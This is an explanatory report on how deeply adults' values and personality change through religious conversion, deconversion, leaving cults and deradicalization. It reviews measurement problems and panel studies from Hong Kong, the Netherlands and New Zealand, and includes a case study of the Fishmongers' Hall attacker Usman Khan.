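# How deeply adults change their values through religious conversion, leaving cults and deradicalization

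## What would it mean for an adult's values to change?

An adult can break with a commitment that used to organize their life by converting to a religion, leaving one, leaving a cult or giving up violent extremism. Psychologists, sociologists and criminologists have mostly studied these changes separately and with different methods, but all four raise the question of how much of the person changes and how much carries over or comes back later.

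In this report, conversion means taking up a religion or creed one did not hold before, and deconversion means giving up a religious affiliation. A high-control group regulates most of its members' daily life, contacts and beliefs. Many former members and most newspapers call such a group a "cult". Former extremists are people who once belonged to a movement that used or defended violence. These categories overlap. For example, a woman who leaves a closed religious commune has both deconverted and left a high-control group.

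This definition of conversion is deliberately minimal. In 1916 the psychologist George Coe proposed one that requires a transformation of the self with radical consequences "in a higher direction". The textbook chapter *Personal Transformation* (2017) presents his definition as still widely acceptable. Using it would decide in advance how deeply converts change, because people who changed little wouldn't count as converts.

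Descriptions of people leaving violent movements need to distinguish disengagement from deradicalization. Disengagement means stopping violent or group activity, whatever one still believes. Deradicalization means giving up the beliefs that justified the violence. Either can happen without the other. A militant may stop because he is tired or has a child, and still think the cause was just. Another may stop believing in the cause but stay for a year because his friends and income are all in the movement. Researchers can check court records to see whether someone offended again, but they learn about beliefs mainly from what the person tells an interviewer, who sometimes has a say over his release. Using one word for both changes would make it easy to mistake a low reoffending rate for evidence that beliefs had changed.

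### How the research began

The psychology of conversion started in the United States in the 1890s. Edwin Starbuck sent Protestants questionnaires about their conversions and published the results in *The Psychology of Religion* (1899). William James drew on that material for *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), where he described conversion as making a divided self whole. According to Stout and Dein's *Religious conversion and self transformation* (2013), this early work took Paul's conversion on the road to Damascus as its model, so it dealt mainly with sudden, emotional, Protestant conversions, often of adolescents. From the early 1960s, researchers with a more sociological approach began to study gradual conversions and converts who went looking for a faith.

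A separate line of work came out of the Cold War. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed people who had been through Chinese "thought reform" or Korean War prison camps, and both published books on it in 1961. In the 1970s, parents whose grown children had joined the Unification Church or the Hare Krishna movement adopted the language of brainwashing, which scholars still dispute. Some hired deprogrammers, who held members against their will and argued with them until they renounced the group. Governments became involved most recently. Norway and Sweden set up programs for people leaving neo-Nazi groups in the late 1990s, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Yemen, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, among others, began trying to talk detained Islamist militants out of their beliefs.

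### What there is to change

Suppose a man called Martin left a strict congregation at thirty-five, after fifteen years. As a member, he held that the elders spoke for God (a belief), thought of himself as one of the saved (an identity), said grace before meals without noticing (a habit), handed over a tenth of his wages (a behavior), and cared more about obedience than independence (a value). He was also orderly and prone to worry, as he had been since school (traits). These can change separately. Martin could lose the belief in an afternoon and still say grace out of habit a year later.

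Personality psychologists arrange some of these things in levels. Saroglou (2015), in *Personality and Religion*, puts the basic traits at the first level, as stable tendencies that depend heavily on genes and temperament. Values, social attitudes, identity and ultimate concerns are at the second and third levels, which form later in life and are more easily shaped by culture. On this scheme, religion should change the upper levels more easily than the traits, and research on converts has mostly found that conversion changes goals more than traits.

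The standard list of personality traits is the Big Five, and people have each trait to a different degree. Someone high in extraversion talks to strangers on the train. A highly agreeable person stays behind to help a colleague carry boxes, and a highly conscientious one pays a bill the day it arrives. Someone high in neuroticism lies awake before a routine medical test. Someone high in openness to experience likes new ideas, art and unfamiliar places.

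Most researchers use the ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished. Each is a broad goal, and researchers focus on how a person ranks them.

| Region of the circle | Value | What matters to someone who ranks it high |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Making up one's own mind about how to live |
| | Stimulation | An exciting life |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure and comfort |
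| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Being visibly good at one's work |
| | Power | Rank, money, influence over others |
| Conservation | Security | A safe family and a safe country |
| | Conformity | Politeness, obedience, keeping the rules |
| | Tradition | Keeping a fast because one's family always kept it |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Helping and forgiving the people close by |
| | Universalism | Equality and peace, for strangers too |

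Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighboring values tend to rise and fall together, and opposite values tend to conflict. Openness is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. If the theory holds, a convert who comes to prize tradition should care relatively less about self-direction, even if nobody preached against it.

Traits and values are harder to tell apart than the lists suggest. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, explain the difference using kindness: a person has the trait if they tend to act kindly, and the value if being kind is an important aim for them. Usually the two go together. Some psychologists think values are only expressions of traits, and this view has some support, since traits predict later values better than values predict later traits.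 But many people aim to be kind and don't manage it, and a new convert may well be one of them.

### Three things that can happen to an old disposition

Take one of Martin's dispositions, his readiness to obey whoever holds authority, and suppose he renounces it when he leaves the congregation.

The change may have overwritten Martin's obedience, so that none of it is left. In that case, when a new manager gives him a pointless order, he asks what it is for. When his father, still a member, tells him to kneel at a funeral, he stays standing and feels no pull to kneel. To become obedient again, he would have to learn obedience about as slowly as anyone else.

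Or he has suppressed his disposition to obey, and it is still there but unexpressed. An observer who followed him through an ordinary week would write down the same things as before, including the question to the manager. But at the funeral he kneels before he has thought about it, or he stays standing and feels sick with guilt for days. A divorce or a phone call from one of the elders might have the same effect. If the obedience comes back, it comes back fast, because he has nothing to relearn.

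In the third case, Martin keeps the same disposition but gives it a new name. He joins a small political party, obeys its organizer as promptly as he once obeyed the elders, and calls this discipline. His answers to a questionnaire about God and scripture would be completely reversed, but someone who watched how he handles instructions from above would see hardly any change.

The first two cases look identical in ordinary circumstances, and anyone who asks only about doctrine could mistake the third for either of them. Real cases will also be mixtures. Martin's obedience might fade by half, or survive only towards older men. The scheme also leaves out the possibility that he never valued obedience and merely complied for fifteen years, in which case leaving revealed his values more than it changed them.

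Something similar can happen when people join a religion. Stout and Dein interviewed eleven born-again Christians at a Church of England congregation in London, and most described actively committing to beliefs they had already vaguely held. One man in his forties disliked the phrase "born again" because, he said, his faith had been "dormant" in the background and had grown from a set of values into something with more meaning. He was looking back after seven years in the church, so he may have remembered the change as neater than it was. But if his account is right, he changed less than the word "conversion" suggests, and on the thin definition he might not be a convert at all.

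### How much adults change anyway

People who never join or leave anything also change, and it is hard to judge a convert's change without knowing how much these people usually change. Researchers commonly measure this with the test-retest correlation, r. They give the same people the same questionnaire twice and check how well they keep their places relative to one another. An r of 1 means that everyone kept their place, and an r of 0 means that the first ranking doesn't help predict the second. For an r between 0 and 1, people who start one standard deviation above the average on a value will, on average, finish r standard deviations above it.

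Lake and colleagues surveyed Australian adults in 2017 and again in 2019. Over the two years, fifteen narrow traits (three for each of the Big Five) correlated .75 on average, and twenty narrow values (a finer division of Schwartz's ten) correlated only .55. But values were generally more stable among people who considered them important. For tradition, the correlation was .37 among people around the 20th percentile in how highly they ranked it, and .90 among those around the 80th. Across all twenty values, the correlation at the 80th percentile averaged .77, against .74 for the traits. So the values people hold most strongly are about as stable as their traits, with benevolence and security as partial exceptions. If this also holds for believers, ordinary life rarely shifts a devout person's attachment to tradition, and losing it would be a major change. These figures may overstate stability,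 because only 2,875 of the 7,453 people who took the first values survey also took the last, and those who stayed were older and cared more about rules and security.

The best evidence on values over longer periods comes from the Netherlands. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of the ten values, all but tradition, seven times. People's scores on the same value correlated about .53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and .44 over the full twelve years.

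That drop is small. If the shortfall in the first year had been lasting change, and the same had happened every year, almost no correlation would have remained by 2020. Much of the shortfall must therefore be noise, because people answer a short questionnaire a little differently on different days. Seven of the nine Dutch values rest on more than one question, with an average reliability of about .69. Dividing their twelve-year correlation of about .45 by that figure roughly corrects for the noise and gives about .65, which brings values close to traits in stability. The correction is crude because this reliability figure measures how well the questions agree with each other on one day.

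*Correlated personality change across time and age* (Olaru and Allemand, 2021) studied traits in two large American panels. Its statistical model removes measurement error, so its figures are higher than raw ones. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) found much the same in 1,110 adults of Mexican origin, a population that earlier panels had mostly missed. The highest figures for values come from *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues), a smaller study of 270 people in their twenties that used a different questionnaire.

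| Study | What the researchers measured | Interval | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | Traits | 2 years | .75 |
| Lake and colleagues | Values | 2 years | .55 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Values, young adults | 4 years, twice | .69, then .77 |
| Leijen and colleagues | Values | 12 years | .44 |
| Atherton and colleagues | Traits | up to 12 years | .66 to .80 |
| Olaru and Allemand | Traits, error removed | 12 years | .64 to .76 |
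| Olaru and Allemand | Traits, error removed | 18 years | .65 to .80 |

Differences between the questionnaires probably explain as much of the spread among the values rows as differences between the people do. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, which covers values related to self-interest, materialism and collectivism, also reports that these values were nearly as stable as traits over three years. This stability doesn't seem to reflect only a steady self-image. In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, other people rated someone's values twice, three years apart, and their ratings were no less stable than the person's own.

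*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of stability figures from 178,503 people, found that personality traits become more stable through youth but little more so after 25. In the Dutch panel, the youngest generation, who were about 21 on average at the start, had a correlation of .34 between their values then and twelve years later, compared with .47 for the baby boomers. Someone who converts at twenty is therefore at an age when values are changing anyway.

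Correlations don't show changes that everyone shares. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, estimated average levels from age 15 to 90 in eight panels with 166,971 people. Extraversion was about 0.8 standard deviations lower at 90 than at 15, and conscientiousness about 0.5 higher. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found in German panels that average values also keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before. Of the 32 characteristics that Wright and colleagues compared, the importance of religion changed least in total over the life course. But this is an average, in which people who find a faith offset people who lose one.

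All these panels included anyone who kept answering, so the figures describe adults in general, some of whom will have joined or left a religion along the way. The figures also describe groups, and individuals within them vary a great deal. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was .70, but for a quarter of the sample it was .47 or lower. Some of that variation is again noise, because each correlation is based on only nine values. Even so, a convert whose priorities look that different after twelve years is still within the range of ordinary Dutch adults.

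## How can anyone tell whether a person's values have really changed?

Five years after leaving his congregation, Martin tells an interviewer that he used to do whatever the elders told him and now makes up his own mind. He may be right, but nobody measured how obedient he was as a member, so the interviewer has to rely on his word for the past as well as the present.

For some things, a person's own word is the only possible evidence. Nobody else can report that they felt a pull to kneel at a funeral, for example. Interviews also bring out changes that nobody thought to ask about in a questionnaire. They are much worse at showing how large a change was, because that depends on people remembering their former selves accurately.

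### Rebuilding the past

People have no stored record of how conscientious they were at twenty-five. When asked, they tend to start from how they are now and adjust for what they believe has happened since, so a man who believes God changed him will adjust a lot.

A convert's church may also shape how he tells his life story. In many congregations, new members describe their conversion in front of the others, and they learn from earlier speakers what to include, usually a bad life followed by a rescue. People who leave cults are often expected to tell the opposite story, of an ordinary person lured in by the group. Counselors, reporters and other former members often ask how that happened, and a woman who joined gladly and was happy for six years may come to remember those years as captivity. Sociologists call this biographical reconstruction. People can do it without being dishonest, and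 their stories may even be true, since some converts did lead bad lives and some groups do deceive recruits.

The problem gets worse when researchers turn such memories into scores. In *Personality change following religious conversion*, Halama and Lačná (2011) asked sixty Slovaks who considered themselves converts to rate themselves first as they remembered being before the conversion and then as they were now. The questionnaires covered the Big Five personality traits, self-esteem and a sense of meaning in life. The converts saw themselves as less neurotic than before and more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and self-assured, and they reported a large gain in meaning.

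Both ratings come from the same person at the same stage of life, so the difference between them has two parts:

perceived change = (now − actual before) + (actual before − remembered before)

The difference between a convert's current score and the score he remembers can come from real change, error in memory, or both. Suppose he rates his neuroticism as 2 now and remembers it as 4 before he converted. If it really was 4, he has improved by two points. If it was 2 all along, he hasn't changed, and the whole difference comes from his memory. Researchers get the same two numbers in both cases. A bigger sample wouldn't help if most converts misremember in the same direction, because the error wouldn't average out.

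Halama and Lačná also had each convert rated by someone who had known them well before and after the conversion. An acquaintance has less reason to flatter the convert and can describe how the convert treats other people. But the acquaintances were also relying on memory, they knew about the conversion, and many had presumably heard the convert's own account of it. The size of the perceived changes was partly related to how religious the converts and the acquaintances were, which Halama and Lačná interpret as a sign of biased recall. That seems the likelier explanation, because a friend's piety shouldn't affect how much the convert changed, but it's also possible that the converts who changed most have the most devout friends.

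The study's abstract mentions no comparison group of people who never converted. Many such people would probably also say they had become calmer and more responsible over the years, and they might be right about responsibility, since average conscientiousness rises with age.

Recalled ratings are better evidence of how converts understand their lives now than of what they used to value. *Perceived Changes in Political Attitudes among Religious Converts in the Czech Republic* uses them this way. The study asked fairly recent converts from several traditions about their politics before and after conversion. It conceded that the accuracy of such recall is "tricky", but argued that perceived changes are worth studying however close they are to the real ones.

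### Who ends up in the sample

Researchers often find former members of high-control groups through support groups, counselors, online forums or other former members. These sources work well for finding people who left angry or badly hurt, but someone who drifted away after eight months and now thinks of it as a phase has no reason to join a support group and may not consider the group they left a cult. Samples also miss people who left and went back, people who are too frightened to talk, and people who have died, some by suicide. Such samples could overstate how thoroughly leavers reject their old beliefs, because people who kept half of those beliefs are less likely to come forward. The easiest former extremists to find give talks in schools or work for exit programs, and those jobs depend on their having changed.

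A panel drawn from the general population avoids much of this, because people enroll before they change. But people also drop out of panels, possibly because of the change researchers want to study. For example, a man who moves into a closed commune will probably stop filling in surveys.

### Measuring people before they change

A prospective study measures people before and after the change, so it doesn't depend on memory. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024) used eleven waves of a Dutch panel of about 20,000 adults to study the 181 who converted to Christianity. As these people approached conversion, they attended more services and prayed more, but their belief in God did not increase. Converts looking back might easily have said that their belief grew first and led them to church. Such studies need large panels because few people convert, and fewer than one in a hundred did in this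 one.

Researchers still need to know what would have happened without the conversion. They usually match each convert with someone of similar age, background and starting values who doesn't convert. If the converts' benevolence rises by 0.3 points and their matches' by 0.2, conversion can account for at most the remaining 0.1, assuming the matching worked. But the matching may have missed something important. For example, a divorce could push someone towards both a church and a new view of what matters. Comparing that person with someone still happily married would make the divorce's effect look like an effect of conversion.

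Even the best panel studies usually rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and the standards people judge themselves by can change. A convert who has begun comparing himself with saints may rate himself as less kind than he did a year ago, even though he now treats people better.

### Tests that don't ask directly

Psychologists have tried to avoid relying on self-description by using implicit measures, which infer a person's associations from their performance on a task. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words or pictures with two keys as fast as they can. The test compares their speed when different categories share a key. Most people, women included, are quicker when "women" shares a key with "home" than when it shares one with "work". To test Martin, a psychologist could pair words for obedience with pleasant words and then with unpleasant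 ones. If Martin was quicker when "obey" shared a key with "good", that might reflect an association left over from the congregation that he doesn't report or doesn't know about.

Most research on changing implicit scores deals with prejudice. Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested nine short interventions on 6,321 students who were not Black. In one, students imagined a white man assaulting them and a Black man rescuing them. All nine reduced the preference for white people over Black people immediately afterwards. When the students retook the test several hours to several days later, none of the nine had a reliable effect.

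The largest immediate effect, more than twice the next largest, came from telling students to fake the test. Their average score went from a clear preference for white people to a slight preference for Black people. A prisoner who knew how the test worked could presumably fake it too. Scores were also unstable over time. In the larger of the two experiments, students' first scores correlated only .25 with their scores at follow-up, while their answers to direct questions about racial preference correlated .86 between sessions. A test this noisy can be used to compare large groups, but it can't establish that a particular person has changed.

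It is also unclear whether people behave differently when their implicit scores change. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The effects on implicit scores were mostly small, and selective publication probably inflated them. The effects on behavior were generally trivial. The researchers found no sign that changes in implicit scores accounted for changes in behavior, though they warn that poor measurement could have hidden a link. Only 6.7% of the samples were followed over time.

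One exception that comes up often is an experiment with 91 students, described in *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, in which a training program lowered IAT scores for eight weeks. The paper calls the result unprecedented then and now, but it is one small experiment. The psychologist Benedek Kurdi, interviewed by Yates (2025) for *Psychology professor proposes a fresh approach to confronting the problem within organizations*, said that nobody has reliably shown an intervention to have effects beyond a few days. He thinks it would be strange if a five-minute exercise could undo forty years of learning. But he also pointed out that implicit bias about sexuality has fallen massively across many countries over fifteen to twenty years, and that individuals seem to be changing too.

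These experiments don't rule out that years in a religion, or years out of one, could change implicit associations. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, followed 165 adults through a longer program of eight weekly sessions on handling stress and dealing with other people. Afterward, participants rated themselves as more extraverted, and their implicit scores for extraversion rose too. They also rated themselves as much more emotionally stable, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but their implicit scores for stability didn't change. They may have been describing the change they had hoped for, or the change may have been real and the implicit test too slow or too crude to detect it. The paper doesn't compare participants with its waiting-list group, so we can't tell how much of either gain came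 from the program.

### Usman Khan

A convert has little to gain from deceiving a researcher, but a prisoner may win an earlier release, a better wing or a looser curfew by persuading staff that he has changed. Prisoners who have changed want these benefits too, and they say the same things as those who are pretending, so staff can't learn much from the words alone.

In 2010 British police arrested Usman Khan, then nineteen, for preparing acts of terrorism. He admitted trying to set up a militant training camp in Kashmir. According to the coroner's report, *Inquests Arising from the Deaths in the Fishmongers' Hall Terror Attack* (2021), prison intelligence reports consistently described him as a leading extremist who bullied and radicalized others, even when he seemed to be working well with staff. In his last year in prison he took courses with Learning Together, a University of Cambridge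 program in which students and prisoners study side by side.

In April 2018 a prison psychologist assessed him with the Extremism Risk Guidelines (ERG 22+). British prisons use these to structure an assessor's judgment of a person's engagement with an extremist cause, their intent, and their capability to do harm. The psychologist concluded that his commitment to extremism was still strong and that he was at high risk of returning to it. Shortly before his release, there was also intelligence that he meant to carry out an attack. MI5 did not pass this on to his probation officer, according to The Independent's *Fishmongers’ Hall terror inquests*.

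Khan's release from prison in December 2018 was automatic, so he hadn't needed to convince anyone to let him out. For most of the next year he appeared to do everything right. He kept to his license conditions, stayed away from old associates and met his mentors, and staff gradually relaxed his curfew. In May 2019 his probation officer and a manager informally lowered his risk rating from "very high" to "high". Later that year the same officer, who was conscientious but had very little experience with terrorist offenders, drafted a new ERG assessment. It was much less detailed than the psychologist's and very optimistic, and in it the officer suggested lowering his assessed risk markedly.

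By autumn Khan was living alone, had no job and had lost his mentors. On November 29 he traveled to a Learning Together event at Fishmongers' Hall in London with knives in his bag and killed Jack Merritt and Saskia Jones, who worked with or supported the program. The jury found that failures in managing him, including a "blind spot" created by his "poster boy" image, had contributed to the deaths. According to the coroner, many who dealt with him either didn't know the risk or chose not to consider it, "preferring to accept his self-presentation as a reformed individual". The BBC's *Could Fishmongers' Hall attacker Usman Khan have been stopped?* also reports that some people in direct contact with him didn't know everything investigators feared.

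Given the intelligence from 2018, Khan probably never reformed and only pretended to. But he bought most of his equipment the day before the attack, after months of growing isolation, so he may instead have partly given up violence and then returned to it. The inquests can't establish what he believed in, say, March 2019.

The two assessments show how much a risk tool depends on who uses it and what they know. The psychologist's assessment was right, and the coroner also praised the ERG reports on Sudesh Amman, who attacked people in Streatham in 2020. These two cases aren't enough to show that the tool is accurate, because both men came to the coroner's attention only after they attacked. We would also need to know how many prisoners with equally alarming reports never hurt anybody.

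### What a clean record can show

Records of behavior don't depend on memory or on a good performance in an interview. For a public worried about attacks, they are also the outcome that matters most. What they reveal about belief is another matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. (Real reoffending figures come in a later section.)

Reoffending rates can't show on their own how many former prisoners have changed their values. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 prisoners are released. In Group A, 80 have given up the beliefs behind their crimes, and in Group B only 20 have. Those who gave them up never reoffend. Group A gets little supervision, and one in four of its 20 remaining believers commits a new offense within five years. Group B is strictly supervised, and only one in sixteen of its 80 believers does. Each group therefore has five reoffenders, although four times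 as many people in Group A gave up their beliefs.

| Invented numbers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up the beliefs | 80 | 20 |
| Still hold them | 20 | 80 |
| Reoffend within five years | 5 | 5 |
| Clean record | 95 | 95 |
| Clean record, but still hold the beliefs | 15 | 75 |

Both groups have a reoffending rate of 5%, so someone who saw only the court records might conclude that the same rehabilitation program had worked equally well in each. A clean record is also weak evidence that any one man has changed his beliefs. In Group A, 80 of the 95 men with clean records (84%) have changed their beliefs, compared with 80% of the whole group. In Group B, 21% of the men with clean records have changed, compared with 20% of the whole group.

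If the strict supervision ended and Group B's 75 remaining believers reoffended at Group A's rate, about 19 of them would commit new offenses over the next five years, compared with about 4 in Group A. A low reoffending rate under supervision is therefore weak evidence of what happens without it. Real records also omit offenses that nobody detected.

### Looking for what is left

The best way to tell whether old values have been overwritten or only suppressed would be to enroll a large number of people while they were still members of a group, measure their values and behavior several times, and wait for some to leave. Researchers would compare those who left with similar members who stayed and with people who had never belonged. They would follow everyone for ten years or more, because a suppressed disposition may not show until a crisis such as a divorce or a death in the family. Acquaintances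 would rate the participants at each stage, so that the study would not depend on anyone's memory of what they used to be like.

All of this could still miss a suppressed disposition if the researchers tested people only in neutral surroundings, so they would also test them in the presence of old cues. Leavers chosen at random might hear a hymn from the congregation or a recording of an elder before a task that measures how readily they follow a pointless instruction. The others would first hear unfamiliar music or a stranger. If leaving overwrote their obedience, both groups should behave like people who never belonged. If they only suppressed it, those who heard the stranger should behave like outsiders, and those who heard the elder should behave more like members. Giving the instruction in other settings, such as a political party, would help to identify people who had only transferred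 their obedience to a new authority.

A hymn can upset a man because it reminds him of his mother, so the comparison should include recordings that are just as emotional but have nothing to do with the group. A strong reaction to the elder's voice would be good evidence that something had survived, but no reaction would be weaker evidence of change, because the researchers might have picked the wrong elder.

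Researchers could not responsibly expose former extremists to the strongest cues, such as an evening with an old recruiter. They would have to wait for such cues to arise in ordinary life, and record what people did when they moved back to their old neighborhood or when supervision ended.

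## Does religious conversion change personality, or only goals and identity?

Research on converts falls well short of that design, but three panel studies have measured people before and after they converted, which helps to test an older claim. In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research of the time and concluded that conversion has little effect on the Big Five traits but can profoundly change a person's goals, feelings, attitudes, behavior, identity and sense of what life means. On this view, a shy, disorganized man who becomes a Baptist would remain shy and disorganized but have different plans for his life.

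Paloutzian and colleagues thought this held for sudden and gradual conversions, and for new religious movements as well as old religions. But they warned that most of the supporting studies were retrospective or had surveyed people only once, and that nobody had sustained a systematic research program.

Part of the claim is also true by definition, because anyone who takes up a religion has changed one part of their identity. It is less obvious that goals that aren't specifically religious, such as getting ahead at work, would change too.

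### Forty-six converts in Hong Kong

For *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues surveyed Chinese participants from Hong Kong and Macau six times over three years. Of the 455 who were not Christians in the first two surveys, 46 called themselves Christians in the last. Almost all of these converts had no religion before, and their average age was about 24. The researchers compared them with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who never were, with both groups matched to the converts on gender, age, education and household income.

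Ten percent is a high conversion rate for three years. The researchers recruited partly through churches, so some future converts may already have been close to joining one. If they had started to change before the first survey, the study would understate the change.

The table shows where the three groups changed differently. The last column gives the share of the variation in people's changes that is associated with group membership. For example, group membership accounts for 5.7% of the variation in how much people's tradition scores changed.

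| What the study measured | What happened to the converts | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Rose toward the Christians' level | 5.7% |
| Achievement | Fell more steeply than in the other groups | 4.0% |
| Benevolence | Rose, while it fell in both other groups | 3.8% |
| Conformity | Fell, away from the Christians' level | 3.5% |
| Power | Hardly changed, while it rose among non-believers | 3.5% |
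| Belief that religion is good for people and society | Rose, but not to the Christians' level | 4.6% |
| Stress | Fell, with less change in the other groups | 6.9% |
| Anxiety | Fell more sharply than in the other groups | 3.9% |
| Big Five traits | Changed no differently from the other groups | Not significant |

These differences are moderate. If the two comparison groups changed by the same amount, the figure for benevolence means the average convert's change was about half a standard deviation above theirs. Roughly 69% of converts would then have gained more than the average non-convert, compared with 50% if conversion made no difference.

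Benevolence and achievement are the best evidence that converts changed goals that aren't religious by definition. On benevolence, converts started close to the non-believers and ended close to the Christians. Power probably shouldn't count as a change in the converts, because the groups diverged when the non-believers came to care more about it. Tradition changed most, but the questionnaire includes being devout as part of tradition, so almost any convert would score higher. Answers to the tradition questions were also inconsistent with each other in this sample (their reliability was .35, and researchers usually want at least .70), so it is hard to know what the score measured.

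The researchers had predicted that conformity would rise, not fall. They suggest that becoming a Christian in a very secular society means going against what most people expect, and that the converts may value conformity more as they settle into a church. This is plausible, but three years was too short to test this.

Hui and colleagues tested 23 characteristics, so about one would be expected to reach statistical significance by chance. Eight did, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, though it may explain one or two. The fall in anxiety could also be regression to the mean, since the converts began with more anxiety than the non-believers, and people who score high on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next.

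With only 46 converts, the study would often have missed a difference in traits of less than half a standard deviation. The researchers also counted how many people changed by at least half a standard deviation on a trait or on a general belief about the world. Converts were no more likely to have done so than people who didn't convert. The study is therefore decent evidence against large changes in personality, but little evidence against small ones.

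### The Netherlands and New Zealand

In *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, Bleidorn and colleagues used a Dutch panel to track 181 converts and 450 people who stopped being Christians. At the time of conversion, converts became slightly less emotionally stable, less extraverted and less agreeable. These changes were unexpected, and the converts' well-being didn't change.

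These are the same converts whose belief in God didn't rise as they approached conversion. Perhaps many had already believed for years before they joined a church. Others may have joined for a spouse or for companionship and never come to believe very firmly. In both cases, conversion would have changed their churchgoing more than their beliefs.

*Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) used nine years of data from a New Zealand panel with 31,604 participants. It measured the Big Five and a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. According to a summary on Patheos, a website about religion, converts' personalities did not change before they converted, but afterwards they became more honest and humble, more conscientious and more neurotic. The summary gives no effect sizes, so these changes may have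 been as small as the Dutch ones.

The next table sets these results beside those of Halama and Lačná, whose Slovak converts had to remember what they used to be like.

| Trait | Halama and Lačná (from memory) | Bleidorn and colleagues | Stronge and colleagues | Hui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | Up | Down | Down | Same as other groups |
| Extraversion | Up | Down | No change reported | Same as other groups |
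| Agreeableness | Up | Down | No change reported | Same as other groups |
| Conscientiousness | Up | No change reported | Up | Same as other groups |

The Slovak converts remembered improving on all four traits, while the Dutch converts got slightly worse on three of them. The simpler explanation is that people who believe God has changed them remember their former selves as worse than they were, though the two groups may really differ. Conscientiousness is the only trait where any of the prospective studies supports what the Slovak converts remembered.

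In both the Dutch and New Zealand studies, converts became a little less emotionally stable. Timing may explain why stress and anxiety fell among the Hong Kong converts instead. The Dutch dip came at the time of conversion, when people may have been quarreling with their families or losing friends, whereas some of the Hong Kong converts had been Christians for up to three years when they took the last survey. A short upheaval followed by recovery would fit both results, but nobody has shown that this happened.

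Leaving a religion did not simply reverse these changes. Dutch leavers became less agreeable, as converts had, and also less conscientious and less open. In New Zealand, people became less agreeable and scored higher on honesty-humility before they left their religion. Another study of people who left Christianity, summarized by the British Psychological Society, also warned against treating leaving as conversion in reverse, because leavers' distress rose in some cases and fell in others.

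Neither the Dutch nor the New Zealand study examined Schwartz's values, so the prospective evidence that conversion changes values more than traits comes mainly from 46 people in Hong Kong. Three panels on three continents found no sign of a large change in traits, so that half of the 1999 claim has held up well. The other half may also be right, but it has been tested much less.

### Do people choose religions that already suit them?

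Religious people tend to be more agreeable than others and to care more about tradition. Religion may make them so (a conversion effect), people who are already like this may be more likely to join and stay (selection), or both may happen.

The Hong Kong study tested selection directly by comparing future converts with other non-Christians before any of them had converted. Their traits, values and symptoms of distress did not reliably predict who would convert. Having religious friends didn't either, which is surprising because converts often say that friends brought them to church. But people who believed there is only one true religion had about nineteen times the odds of converting. That number is very imprecise because there were so few converts, but the link makes sense, since someone who thinks all religions are partly true has less reason to commit to one.

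Hui and colleagues' study was too small to support their conclusion that anyone can become a Christian, whatever their predispositions. It could have missed modest differences before conversion as well as modest changes after it. On conformity, the future converts began about midway between the non-believers and the Christians, which may have been chance or weak selection.

*The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) compared Americans whose religious affiliation had changed with those whose affiliation had not, and found a different pattern. People who had joined a religion put more weight on some conservation values than people with no affiliation did, and they cared even more about security than people who had always been religious did. But one of the researchers says in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *'Residue effect'*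 that the study couldn't establish whether people picked up this concern for security in their new religion or joined because they already had it.

In the New Zealand results, converts' traits didn't shift before they converted, so people weren't gradually becoming more like believers and then joining. Converts could still have differed from other non-believers by a steady amount all along, so the results don't rule out selection. Among people who left their religion, some of the personality change came before they left, so leaving can't have caused that part.

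Researchers can use much larger samples if they study religiosity in general, not just conversion. Suppose agreeable people are more religious on average. If religion makes people agreeable, someone whose religiosity rises above her usual level should later become more agreeable than usual for her. If the link comes only from lasting differences between people, her agreeableness should not change.

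Lenhausen, Schwaba and colleagues (2023), in *Transactional effects between personality and religiosity*, tested whether changes in religiosity and personality predict each other, using eleven annual surveys of over 12,000 Dutch adults. When they compared different people, all of the Big Five traits were linked to religiosity. More religious people were more agreeable and conscientious, and less emotionally stable, extraverted and open, as Lenhausen describes in *Religiosity Change and its Effects on Personality*. Most of these links disappeared when the researchers looked at changes within the same person. People whose belief in God grew later became more agreeable, and people who became more agreeable or extraverted later believed more strongly. Changes in prayer and attendance showed no such links with any trait.

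This finding and the drop in agreeableness among the Dutch converts could both be correct, because the Dutch converts' belief had not increased before they changed their affiliation.

Even the link with agreeableness may be specific to the Netherlands or to this method. Joshanloo (2023), in *Within-person associations between Big Five traits and religiosity*, followed 6,455 Americans through three surveys about ten years apart. Agreeable people were more religious (a correlation of .31), but a rise in someone's religiosity did not predict any of their traits a decade later. Only one of the ten possible links was significant, and it was small. People whose openness was one standard deviation above their own usual level were about a twentieth of a standard deviation less religious than usual ten years later. Even if none of the ten links were real, there would be about a 40% chance that at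 least one would appear significant. Also, 59% of the participants missed at least one of the three surveys.

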